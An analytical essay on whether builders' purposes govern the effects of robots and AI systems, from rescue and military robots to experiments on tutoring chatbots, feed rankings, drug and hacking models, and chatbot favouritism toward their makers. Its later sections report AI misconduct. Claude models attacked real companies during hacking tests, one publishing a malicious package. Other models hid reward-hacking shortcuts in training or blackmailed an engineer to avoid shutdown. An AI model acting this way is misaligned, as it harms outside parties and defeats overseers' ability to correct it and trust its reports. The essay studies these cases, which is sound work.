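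Murphy's team discovered another gap on the drive to New York, when they realised they had no idea what to do if a robot found someone alive. Later they took turns playing trapped victims and found the robots frightening. Most were black and loud, and they came out of the dark with bright lights. With colleagues at Stanford, Murphy then designed Survivor Buddy, a robot that lets a trapped person talk to friends or watch television while waiting. An army scouting a bunker would have little reason to add those features. Murphy's wish to rescue people did shape this robot, but she learned how to design for that purpose only through a disaster and role-play.

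By 2016, CRASAR had counted robots at 49 further disasters in 17 countries. Ground robots worked at 24 of them, and most of those robots were models that had been used at the World Trade Center. The count covers deployments, so it doesn't measure how many lives the robots saved. Some recent work, such as the Japanese army's supply runs at Noto in 2024, can keep people alive but wouldn't be included in a count of people found.

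### PackBot

iRobot's PackBot, the successor to Urbie, went back and forth between disasters and wars. At the World Trade Center, the federal rescue teams turned it down because it was plainly an early prototype. CRASAR tried it unofficially for a few hours in damaged buildings nearby, where mud on the stairs stopped it from reaching the top.

Ten months later the PackBot was in Afghanistan. According to NASA, General Jack Keane, the army's vice chief of staff, saw pictures of soldiers clearing caves with grappling hooks and wondered why they weren't using the robots the military had paid for. Troops then sent PackBots ahead of them into caves and bunkers and across live minefields. In Iraq, soldiers used a model with a two-metre arm to deal with roadside bombs. The bombs wrecked several of the robots, which NASA credits with saving lives. After the 2011 earthquakes in New Zealand and Japan,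 PackBots searched the cathedral in Christchurch and worked at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant.

In a cave, beside a roadside bomb and in a damaged reactor, the robot had nearly the same job: going first into a place that might kill a person. iRobot built it for that job, and it did the job for whoever owned it. If the engineers' purpose was to keep people out of danger, the tool view's prediction about them holds up well here.

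It holds up less well if their purpose was to do good for everyone affected. A robot that makes it safer to clear a bunker helps an army to win, which is bad for the people inside. Blitch seems to have felt this difficulty. When Wired asked whether such machines would make leaders more willing to go to war, he fell silent, then answered, "A robot is not a weapon." He added that machines for fighting wars might create more war, and that he did not want to go down in history as "the father of weaponized robots".

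### Dallas, 2016

On the night of 7 July 2016, Micah Johnson shot dead five police officers at a protest in Dallas. Police cornered him in a building and negotiated for hours without success. *An Apparent First in U.S. Law Enforcement Use of Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (James, 2016), a briefing for Congress, describes how the police then used a remote-controlled bomb-disposal robot to place a pound of C-4 explosive behind a wall next to Johnson and set it off, killing him. It was apparently the first time that American police had used a robot to kill someone.

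The robot, an Andros Mark V-A1 from the arms company Northrop Grumman, needed no new parts for this. Its arm is built to let an officer handle a bomb from a distance, and it can just as easily carry one to a person. Police had already used such robots for other purposes. Live Science's *'Bomb Robot' Kills Dallas Shooter* describes a 2015 standoff in San Jose in which officers used a bomb-disposal robot to bring a phone and a pizza to a man threatening suicide on an overpass.

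After Dallas police killed a gunman with a robot, their chief, David Brown, said that other options "would have exposed our officers to grave danger" (Los Angeles Times, *Dallas police used a robot to kill a gunman*, 2016). People build bomb-disposal robots to protect officers too, so in that narrow sense the police used the machine for its intended purpose. A builder's aim of protecting the operator does not by itself rule out using the robot to harm others.

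Experts disagreed about whether the robot mattered. Some told reporters that if police may lawfully shoot a man who is firing at them, using a robot instead of a sniper makes no moral difference. Others worried that police would kill more readily if they could do so from safety. Both could be right, since using a robot might not change whether a particular killing is justified but could still lead police to kill more often.

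Police have so far rarely used robots to kill, which fits the builders' purposes. James reports that the Defense Department gave police 479 bomb-disposal robots between 2006 and 2014, and police had other robots too. Yet Dallas was the first known case of police killing someone with a robot. Police had sometimes used robots for lesser force, such as spraying a robbery suspect with tear gas in Ohio in 2014. But the robots' design can't explain why killings were so rare, because nothing in it stopped the Dallas police. The law on deadly force and the habits of police departments are more likely explanations. James suggests that Congress could strengthen such limits by attaching conditions to the robots it lets the military give away.

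### A boycott in South Korea

KAIST, a leading South Korean science university, built the humanoid robot that won DARPA's disaster-response contest in 2015. In February 2018, the university opened a laboratory with Hanwha Systems, an arms company. Jun (2018), in *Hanwha, KAIST to develop AI weapons*, reported that the two were joining a global competition to develop autonomous arms. The four projects that a Hanwha official listed sound less dramatic: a command system, navigation for an unmanned submarine, a system for training aircrew, and software for tracking objects.

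That April, more than 50 researchers from 30 countries announced a boycott of KAIST. They would not visit the university, host its staff or join its projects until its president assured them that the laboratory would not develop "autonomous weapons lacking meaningful human control". Conn (2018), in *AI and Robotics Researchers Boycott South Korea Tech Institute*, reprints the letter, whose signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Crowder (2018) reported that Ronald Arkin, a roboticist who had written software for DARPA's tactical robots, thought it "a bit extreme" to shun a whole university over one laboratory.

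The boycott lasted less than a week. KAIST's president, Shin Sung-chul, said the university had no intention of developing killer robots. He also promised it would do no research "counter to human dignity", including research on autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. The researchers accepted his assurances and called off the boycott on 9 April.

The promise was narrow, as KAIST said at the same time that it would keep working with Hanwha (Park, 2018, *Global AI experts boycott KAIST over 'killer robots'*). Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales, who organised the boycott, did not object to all military robots. He told Times Higher Education (2018) that clearing a minefield was "a perfect job for a robot".

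The laboratory's output since then is hard to establish. KAIST's *History of Institute for Security Convergence* lists a Hanwha Systems AI defence centre, probably the same one, under October 2017 but mentions no results. KAIST's other defence work has grown. In 2019 it won a seven-year project to host a national research centre for defence AI. Woo's *Hanwha Systems Begins Development of 'Swarm Search Autonomous Unmanned Submarine'* reports that in 2021 KAIST joined a Hanwha Systems project on unmanned submarines that search in swarms, which the company presented as a help to rescuers at sea.

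Two years later Hanwha Aerospace, part of the same group as Hanwha Systems, opened a centre at KAIST for military vehicles that drive themselves over rough ground. The centre's researchers included a professor who had just won an international contest for four-legged robots that walk on their own, according to the Asia Business Daily's *Hanwha Aero Partners with KAIST to Develop Autonomous Driving Technology*.

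None of these announcements shows KAIST breaking its promise. A vehicle that finds its own way across a field could carry a stretcher or a gun that a soldier fires remotely, and the promise allows both. The boycott got KAIST to publicly rule out one kind of weapon, but KAIST said it had never meant to build that kind, so the boycott may not have changed its research.

The skills behind the prize-winning humanoid have also gone into a military robot. Rainbow Robotics, a company that grew out of KAIST's humanoid laboratory, helped Hyundai Rotem develop the four-legged machine for the South Korean army. Its main job is to check a building for threats before troops go in. It can also carry a remotely operated handgun, according to The Korea Times' *Arms agency test-deploys multi-legged counter-terrorism robot* (2024).

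### The 2022 pledge

Hyundai Rotem belongs to the same South Korean group that bought control of Boston Dynamics in 2021. A year later, Boston Dynamics led an open letter in which six companies promised not to arm their general-purpose robots. The promise applied only to the companies that signed it, so it did not stop Hyundai Rotem from offering the army a robot that can carry a gun.

ANYbotics and the other signatories worried about robots that are "widely available to the public" and can reach places where people live and work (Fortune, 2022). In the same letter, they advertised their new robots as more affordable, more adaptable and easier to operate than earlier ones. These qualities appeal to a fire brigade with a small budget, but also to anyone who wants to mount a rifle on a robot.

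The pledge has been least effective with Unitree, the Chinese signatory, whose robots had already appeared armed in exercises with Chinese troops. In August 2026, Udinmwen reported in *China’s newest robotic wolf climbs rocks, and carries heavy loads* that an armed version of the company's new wheeled robot had appeared in joint military drills in Mongolia weeks before Unitree unveiled the robot. It is unclear who supplied it and who added the weapon.

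That uncertainty matters because the companies promised not to arm robots themselves and not to support others in doing so. A manufacturer may have kept both promises if an army buys its robots from a dealer and fits the guns itself. But a manufacturer that delivers robots to soldiers, knowing they plan to arm them, has broken the second promise on any ordinary reading. Outsiders cannot easily tell these cases apart, and the companies appointed no inspector to do so.

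Unitree has since moved closer to selling force. *Unitree Unveils Fearsome Bodyguard Robot* (Landymore, 2026) describes a teaser in which the company's new robot performs "all kinds of heroic interventions". A bodyguard's job is to stop people, even if it never carries a weapon, and the pledge covered only weapons.

These reports concern one signatory out of six, so they don't show that the pledge failed everywhere. But Unitree is an important exception because it sells many robots at low prices. Martina reported that China's manufacturing industry lets it mass-produce its robot dogs. A pledge by makers of expensive robots does little to limit how many people can arm a robot if another company keeps selling cheap ones. Open Robotics, another signatory, gives its robot software away, so it cannot choose its users.

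### Who pays for a rescue robot?

In these cases the funder, the builder and the user often wanted different things from the same machine. The builder's purpose was the best guide to what a robot could do. Someone who knew only that PackBot's engineers wanted it to enter dangerous places ahead of people could have predicted most of its uses, but not whom it would help, because armies and fire brigades decided that later. The tool view is therefore about half right, since engineers could build a robot to crawl through rubble but couldn't ensure that it would be used only for rescue.

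Builders could keep more control by designing machines that are useful for rescue and little else, as Murphy tried to do with Survivor Buddy, but money for such machines is scarce. In 2004, three years after the World Trade Center attacks, no federal rescue team in the United States owned a robot. In 2016 CRASAR noted that the European Union and Japan were funding disaster-robot projects worth $20 million to $35 million each, while the United States had no dedicated programme on that scale. American rescuers have had to rely largely on robots that armies, bomb squads and pipe inspectors paid for. CRASAR also remarked that roboticists often say they want to help with search and rescue, much as doctors say they want to cure cancer. Many of them no doubt mean it, but their robots will mostly suit the needs of the buyers.

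## Does the same technology have different effects when built for a different purpose?

The history of rescue robots can't show what would have happened if the same engineers had built the same machine for another purpose. Researchers can come closer to that comparison with software by copying a system, changing its objective, giving the versions to similar groups of people and comparing the outcomes.

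### A chatbot and a tutor

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports one such test, run in a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. The researchers gave nearly a thousand maths students one of three kinds of help. Some classes practised with only their textbooks and notes. Others had laptops with GPT Base, a plain chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4. The rest had GPT Tutor, which used the same model and the same screen. The two chatbots differed only in their prompts, the written instructions that a model receives before a conversation starts, which students could not see.

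The school had already placed students in ordinary classes at random, and the researchers randomly assigned whole classes to the three groups. Each class had four 90-minute sessions. In each one, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the students practised and then sat an exam without books or laptops. Every exam problem closely resembled one they had just practised. Independent graders marked the practice and the exam, and both counted towards the students' grades.

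| Average marks out of 100 | Practice, with help | Exam, without help |
|---|---:|---:|
| Textbooks only | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

Both chatbots helped students during practice, GPT Tutor far more than GPT Base. In the exam, students who had used GPT Base scored 17% lower than the textbook group, who had never had a chatbot. Students who had used GPT Tutor did about as well as the textbook group.

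The likely reason is that students used GPT Base to avoid the work. Their most common message to it was "What is the answer?", and when the researchers repeatedly asked it that question, it was right only about half the time. Its errors in reasoning lowered students' practice marks but had no detectable effect on their marks for the matching exam problems. Students who had studied a wrong method would probably have repeated it in the exam, so students seem to have copied answers without studying them. GPT Tutor asked students what they had tried and then gave a hint. Students sent it more messages than they sent GPT Base and spent 13% more time with it.

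*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, prints both chatbots' prompts. Both prompts gave the model the goal of tutoring the student, but stating that goal did not protect students' learning. GPT Base's prompt also told the model to follow the student's instructions carefully, and students told it to give them the answer. GPT Tutor's prompt added a rule against giving the full solution, along with teachers' notes on common mistakes.

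It also contained the correct solution to each problem, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of withholding answers from the benefit of giving the tutor correct ones. The experiment covered one school, and students sat each exam straight after practising, so it gives little evidence of what they remembered a month later. Students who practised with GPT Tutor also did no better in the exam than those who used textbooks, although they believed they had done better. Field trials would be needed to find out whether such tutors raise marks over a school year.

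Another limit is that the experiment measured a design's effect only on students who could not switch to another tool. A teacher and a member of staff watched each class to make sure that nobody opened another website. At home, a student whose tutor gives only hints can open a plain chatbot instead.

The choice of model may matter less than how someone sets it up. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis of many studies, found no significant difference in learning between AI products or between older and newer versions of ChatGPT. This is weak evidence, because the analysis could have missed a small difference, but it fits the results from Turkey, where the same model had two quite different effects.

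### What a feed is built to maximise

Builders also put a purpose into a social-media feed when they decide what its algorithm measures. The algorithm scores each post and puts the highest-scoring posts at the top. In April 2023, Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, including whether a user would share a tweet, reply to it or linger on it for at least two minutes.

Two months earlier, Milli, Carroll and colleagues had tested what this algorithm showed people (*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, 2025). They recruited 806 American users and collected the first ten tweets the algorithm had picked for each, along with the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed. The users then answered questions about all the tweets in a shuffled order.

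The researchers measured differences in standard deviations (SD), which reflect how much a measurement usually varies. A rise of 0.2 SD moves someone from the middle of a group to above about 58% of it. The algorithm's picks expressed more anger than the tweets in the chronological list, by 0.47 SD, and more hostility towards the other political side, by 0.24 SD. After reading them, users felt worse about that side, by 0.17 SD. Users also liked the algorithm's political picks less than the political tweets in the chronological list, though they slightly preferred its picks overall.

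A company that makes its money from advertising wants people to stay, and anger seems to have come with the posts that kept them on Twitter. This could happen without anyone at Twitter wanting angry users. The result supports the idea that a builder's goal shapes a system's effects, but it also shows that a system can have effects outside that goal.

Milli and colleagues then sorted the same tweets for a different purpose, building each user a feed from the ten tweets the user had most wanted to see. This feed was calmer, happier and less partisan than the engagement feed. But most of the improvement came from dropping tweets by the other side and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common, and users' feelings about their opponents did not differ significantly from those after the engagement feed.

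Giving people what they said they wanted partly meant sparing them criticism, though it sounds like a kinder purpose than holding their attention. The researchers then tested a small change: when a reader wanted two tweets equally, they put the less hostile one first. This sharply reduced hostility without showing readers more tweets from their own side.

Nobody used these alternative feeds. The researchers could choose from only about twenty tweets per person, and Twitter's algorithm had picked half of those. A platform choosing from millions of posts might find civil ones from the other side that people would welcome. The mismatch persisted after Twitter was renamed X. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the values expressed in 715 American users' feeds with the values those users said they held,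 and traced the mismatch to conflicts within what people engage with.

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (2024, published in Science in 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues changed the X feeds of 1,256 Democrats and Republicans as they used the site during the 2024 presidential campaign. Participants installed a browser extension that sent their feed to a language model. The model checked political posts for eight attitudes, such as support for undemocratic practices or opposition to working with the other party, and flagged posts that expressed at least four.

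The extension left all feeds unchanged for three days, then altered some participants' feeds for a week. In one experiment it moved flagged posts far down, and in the other it added more flagged posts from other participants' feeds. Each experiment had a control group with unchanged feeds. "We didn't remove anything," Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University. Jia said removing posts might have raised concerns about censorship.

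On a scale from 0 to 100, people who saw fewer hostile posts rated the other party 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group did, and people who saw more rated it 2.5 degrees cooler than theirs did. Both shifts are small, though Piccardi and colleagues compare each to about three years of change in Americans' feelings about the other party. The confidence interval for the warming ran from 0.15 to 4.1 degrees, so the true effect could be close to zero. The result is more credible because showing people more hostile posts had the opposite effect.

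Participants reported less anger and sadness while scrolling through the calmer feed, but this difference was gone in a survey after the experiment. The researchers measured feelings about the other party only a day after the week ended, and only among people whose feeds contained a fair amount of politics.

In earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election, replacing the engagement algorithm with a chronological feed did not measurably change users' polarisation. Piccardi's team thinks that such changes were too diffuse, because a chronological feed still carries plenty of hostility. But some of those experiments ran for up to three months, so attitudes may instead have drifted back as people got used to the new feed. Only a longer trial of the targeted method could settle this.

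The reordering had no measurable effect on how long people spent on X or how often they liked and shared posts. If that held for months as well as for a week, a platform could not easily claim that its business depends on promoting hostile posts. The researchers did not need X's permission, and *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* presents this as one of the method's main advantages. With a browser extension, they partly replaced the purpose that X's engineers had built into the feed. Outsiders could do this for good or ill, since the researchers used the same model to find hostile posts whether they were burying or promoting them.

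### A drug model with its goal reversed

In 2022, Fabio Urbina and colleagues showed how easily they could reverse one goal of a model that their company used to propose molecules for new medicines. The model normally favoured molecules that looked useful and avoided those that looked toxic. When the researchers changed it to favour the toxic-looking ones instead, it proposed a large number of likely poisons, including some known chemical weapons. They made none of these molecules. They had given misuse little thought before, and they published the result as a warning to their field.

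A defender of the tool view can point out that the same model produced candidate medicines when its builders wanted medicines, and poisons only when somebody deliberately asked for them.

Someone who thinks misuse is inevitable can argue from the same facts. A model has to recognise poisons to avoid them, so the ability that made the drugs safer also made the reversal possible. The builders could not have removed that ability without making the model worse at designing safe drugs. Their good purpose also did nothing to stop the next person from using the model to look for poisons instead.

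Each reading is partly right, because they concern different periods. The first describes the model while its builders control it, and the second describes what it could do once somebody else has it. Turning a list of molecules into a weapon still takes someone who wants to make the poison and is able to, and the experiment did not measure how many such people there are. It shows that a harmful use can be very close to a good one, but that is far from showing that the harmful use must happen.

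### Taking the hacking out of Kimi

Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, faced a similar problem with hacking. In October 2026 it announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and alter. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) says the announcement came amid growing fears that AI will make hacking worse. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data so that the release would not extend what freely available models could do.

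The company also trained a version without the cuts and compared it with the released version. This was nearly an ideal experiment, since both versions had the same builder and differed in one decision. On Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, the version without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version solved 81%.

How large that difference looks depends on the comparison. Moonshot's cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But they removed only about a sixth of the improvement over the company's previous model, Kimi K3, which had solved 33.3%. The score rose by almost 48 points with the cuts and would have risen by 57 without them.

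The rest probably came from making the model better at everything else. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the new model has the same base as K3 and differs mainly in its later training, which covered hundreds of kinds of task. Moonshot succeeded in making it a strong programmer. It scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, just behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. Finding a flaw to repair it takes much the same skill as finding one to break in, so these two purposes conflicted.

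A builder willing to give up more programming ability might have cut the hacking score further, but Moonshot's figures cover only one set of cuts, so we can't tell by how much. Moonshot's choice seems to have had little effect on what attackers can get. They can freely download a rival open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which solved 85.7% of the same tasks by Moonshot's own count.

### Chatbots on their makers' scandals

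Builders may also want a model to serve them. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) tested whether chatbots are lenient towards the companies that made them. They gathered 206 negative news stories about seven AI companies and asked 21 models, three from each company, to discuss them. They used 25 types of question, such as whether the story was accurate, how it reflected on the chief executive and whether it was a reason to boycott the company. Other language models then graded how favourable each answer was.

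Some models give more positive answers than others overall, and some scandals are worse than others. To account for both, the researchers tested whether a model's answers about its own company were more favourable than expected, given its answers about other companies and other models' answers about the same stories. On their scale, 0 means no favouritism, and 1 means entirely favourable answers about the model's own company and entirely unfavourable ones about the rest.

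| Company | Favouritism towards itself |
|---|---:|
| xAI | 0.148 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 |
| Meta | −0.003 |
| Google | −0.011 |

The first four results are very unlikely to be due to chance, while the last three are indistinguishable from zero. Even xAI's figure is about 15% of the theoretical maximum, though no usable chatbot could come near that maximum without everyone noticing. One of the most lopsided answers came from a DeepSeek model and concerned an accusation that DeepSeek had improperly taken data from OpenAI. Its conclusion was that regulation should follow evidence and "not competitive panic".

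The companies' public statements did not predict these results well. xAI advertises its chatbot, Grok, as "truth-seeking". In their published rules, OpenAI forbids its assistant to steer users towards an agenda of its own, and Anthropic asks Claude to be even-handed on political and social topics. DeepSeek, whose models showed the second-strongest favouritism, writes that "the technology itself is neutral". Finke and Casper found no comparable statements about manipulation or conflicts of interest from Google or Alibaba, whose models showed no favouritism. Seven companies are too few to establish a pattern, but a stated purpose is weak evidence about what a model does.

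The experiment can't show where the favouritism came from. A company might have trained it in on purpose. Anthropic, for example, tells Claude in its rules to be careful about actions that could damage the company's reputation, which might lead Claude to excuse the company's scandals even though the rules don't order it to. A company might also have caused the favouritism by accident, perhaps by training on its own employees' writing. Or a model might have picked up the habit of protecting its maker without anyone training it to. Only deliberate training would be a straightforward case of builders getting what they wanted. If models developed the habit by themselves, the tool view would have more trouble explaining it, because the effect would not come from anyone's purpose.

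At all four companies whose models showed clear favouritism, the newest model showed the least. The companies may be fixing the problem, or newer models may be better at recognising tests. Claude models sometimes remarked that a story looked like a trap. Only Claude models warned users that they were made by the company under discussion. Builders could train any model to give this warning, so that users would at least know to allow for bias.

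### How far the effects reach

In the classroom and feed experiments, design changed what happened during use more than it changed people afterwards. The classroom figures below are GPT Tutor's results minus GPT Base's.

| Comparison | During use | Effect on people's skills or attitudes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Tutor against GPT Base | Practice marks 0.78 SD higher | Exam marks 0.18 SD higher |
| Engagement feed against recent tweets | Tweets 0.47 SD angrier | Feelings about the other side 0.17 SD worse |
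| Feed with hostile posts pushed down against normal feed | 91% fewer hostile posts seen | Feelings about the other party 2.1 degrees warmer |

The measures differ too much for a strict ranking, but it makes sense that the effects get smaller. People already have years of schooling and settled political opinions, and a few hours with a program can change those only so much. A small effect can still be worth having. GPT Tutor's advantage came from a page of instructions and some teachers' notes, which are easy to reuse. People also use a feed every day, and a one-week experiment can't show whether its effect would build up over the years or whether they would get used to it.

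The Kimi and corporate-loyalty tests measure only what the models produce. We cannot predict from an 81% score on a hacking test how many more break-ins will follow, and a flattering summary of a scandal does harm only if somebody believes it.

Changing the purpose of the ranking also left the platform's power over its users in place, although a calmer ranking makes this kind of domination less harmful. In the X experiment, 74% of participants noticed no effect on their experience, even though the extension was changing how they felt about millions of their fellow citizens. They had agreed to take part, but a platform can reorder its feed without asking. Its owner might choose the calmer ranking this year and the angrier one next year, and users would have little say in either.

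## Do AI systems carry out the purposes their builders give them?

The tool view depends on a system doing what its builders intend. The researchers who changed the purpose of a chatbot or a feed could check this because they measured what each version did. Checking is harder for most builders, because a goal such as helping the sickest patients is difficult to measure. They instead give the system a measurable stand-in, which may differ from the goal. A model that learns by trial and error can also pick up habits that nobody chose. Both are forms of misalignment, in which a system pursues aims or uses means that its builders did not intend.

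### Predicting cost in place of need

American health systems run programmes that give extra nursing and appointments to patients with complicated illnesses. Because these programmes are expensive, hospitals use software to help choose the patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used product of this kind, using its scores and the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital.

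The software gave each patient a risk score. The hospital automatically put patients in the top 3% forward for the programme and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile. At the cut-off for the top 3%, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients had 3.8. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker than a White patient to get the same score.

The software did not use race. Its makers had trained it to predict how much each patient would cost in the following year, and its predictions were about equally accurate for both groups. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest this is because poverty makes it harder to get to a clinic or take time off work, many Black patients distrust the health system, and some doctors treat them differently. Because less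 money was spent on Black patients' care, the software scored them as healthier than they were, and predicting cost more accurately would not have solved this.

The researchers trained three new models on the same data, each to predict something different, to see how much the target mattered. They then looked at the patients each model ranked in its top 3%.

| What the model predicted | Share of all costs in its top 3% | Share of all active chronic illnesses | Black patients in its top 3% |
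|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three models predicted all three outcomes reasonably well, so an engineer looking only at accuracy could have defended any of them. But the model built to predict illness put nearly twice as many Black patients in the top group as the model built to predict cost. The mistake of targeting cost was also standard practice. When the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used products, it judged them by how well they predicted cost.

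The study's larger and best-known figure comes from a simulation. The researchers replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally sick. This raised the Black share of the top group from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation shows how big the gap was, but none of the retrained models raised the Black share nearly that much.

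The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then changed only the target, to a mixture of predicted health and predicted cost, and the excess fell 84%, to 7,758. The change largely repaired the scores, but the company had not yet put it into its product, so the figure doesn't measure any extra care that patients received.

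Nobody had set out to pass over sick Black patients, though a defender of the tool view could say, with some truth, that the programme was partly meant to save money and that software built to predict cost did its job. The company agreed to change the target when it learned what was happening, but its good intentions helped only after somebody had compared the software's selections with patients' actual health. Doctors had the final say on many enrolments and could have made that comparison one patient at a time, but they corrected only a small part of the bias.

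### Hacking tests that reached real companies

The health software had one target, which its makers had written down. A large language model's habits come from training on enormous amounts of text and many kinds of task, so nobody can look them up in the same way.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions when Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests of their hacking ability. Each test was a "capture the flag" exercise, in which the model had to break into a fictional company's machine and find a hidden piece of information. According to the prompts, the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test environment, which an outside partner had built, connected to the internet. The prompts also did not limit where the model could look. Anthropic ran these tests without the anti-hacking filters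 it puts on its public models.

Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with a name like its fictional target's. It recognised that the company was real but assumed that the company was part of the exercise, then downloaded its users' data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model lost its target when the test machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. It searched for the machine, concluded that the internet around it was a replica, and broke into unrelated organisations' systems. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked outside systems after failing to find a way to end its task.

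The case that worried Anthropic most involved Claude Mythos 5. The model had read that an employee of the fictional company regularly installed a software package that did not yet exist on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. It set out to publish a malicious package under that name. It needed an email address to open an account, and for a while it looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. It eventually published the package, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security firms that scan new packages. One of them leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter the firm's live database.

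As it worked, Mythos 5 wrote in its reasoning that PyPI's bot protection "smells like the REAL internet". In its next step, it wrote that uploading the package to the real PyPI would not be okay, and then that it was fairly confident it was in a simulation.

Anthropic tested whether this was an honest mistake. Researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident on its own, and they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly drawn that conclusion about only 1% of its actions. The researchers also restarted the model just before it committed to the upload and gave it stronger signs that the internet was real. The share of runs in which it acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the test environment stayed at about 45%. It gave up its original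 route to PyPI only when a message plainly stated that the host was on the live internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of runs.

The model's own momentum seems to have been part of the problem. When the researchers inserted a reminder to attack only the systems named in the task, the model stopped 90% of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time if it had taken three more turns since then.

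In its first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published in July, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to operational failures, since the models had kept writing that they were in a simulation. In September it withdrew that reading, saying it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote. It now blamed recklessness in pursuing a task and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. It judged the incidents serious but narrow. The models kept to the exercise they had been given, worked alone and did not hide what they had done.

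These incidents are a problem even for the looser tool view, which holds that a system's effects depend on the purpose of whoever controls it. Nobody at Anthropic or its partner wanted to attack a real company. People had told the models to hack something, which explains why the models hacked, but not why the target was a real company. The incidents are weak evidence that AI will seek power for itself, because Anthropic found no sign that the models had any goal beyond the task.

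The people running a test can also change such behaviour easily. When researchers gave the internal research model a command for ending a broken exercise without penalty, it always gave up within four turns of finding that its target was gone.

### A penalty that hid the shortcuts

Developers train many models by letting them attempt tasks and scoring the results. A model may then learn shortcuts that earn a high score without achieving the task's purpose. One way to catch these shortcuts is to read the reasoning the model writes before it answers.

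In a small training run, Google accidentally penalized a model's written reasoning for shortcuts. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, shortcut-related terms became 61% less common in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

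If those signs are a fair count, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start of training there were 126 at the end, and the number that went unmentioned roughly quadrupled, from 11 to about 46. Google had made much the same mistake as the makers of the health software, because it penalized words about shortcuts rather than the shortcuts themselves.

Google compared this with a similar run in which the reasoning did not affect the score. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in mentions, but does not show that it caused the rise in shortcuts. The penalised run was not part of any model Google released. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) uses it to explain why Google avoids penalising what a model writes in its reasoning.

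Other developers have made similar errors. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on Anthropic's August 2026 report, Zvi Mowshowitz lists several that the company disclosed, including exposing models' reasoning to grading and training directly on misaligned behaviour in a production run.

Learning to take shortcuts might also affect a model's other behaviour. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to misbehave in other ways. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes an attempt to reproduce this with openly available models. The models learned to cheat consistently and then misbehaved severely in some tests, but the rates were not high and varied between tests. Cheating therefore seems to lead to wider misbehaviour in some conditions, but builders can't yet assume either outcome.

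### Giving a model reasons

Builders have also trained models to behave as they want, with considerable success. In 2025 Anthropic published tests in which models from several companies faced fictional dilemmas at work. Some blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, and Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96% of cases. According to Anthropic's summary of its later work, every Claude model released from Haiku 4.5 up to May 2026 had a perfect score on this test.

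Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, investigated what had gone wrong and which kinds of training could fix it. They think the main cause was that safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats. When a model acted by itself using software tools, it seems to have fallen back on patterns from the text it had first learned from, which included science fiction about AI systems that behave badly. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as if its safety training applied mainly to a character called Claude.

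The researchers first trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an AI resisted temptations much like those in the tests. Its average rate of misbehaviour on three tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When the example answers also explained the ethical reasons for acting well, the rate fell to about 3%.

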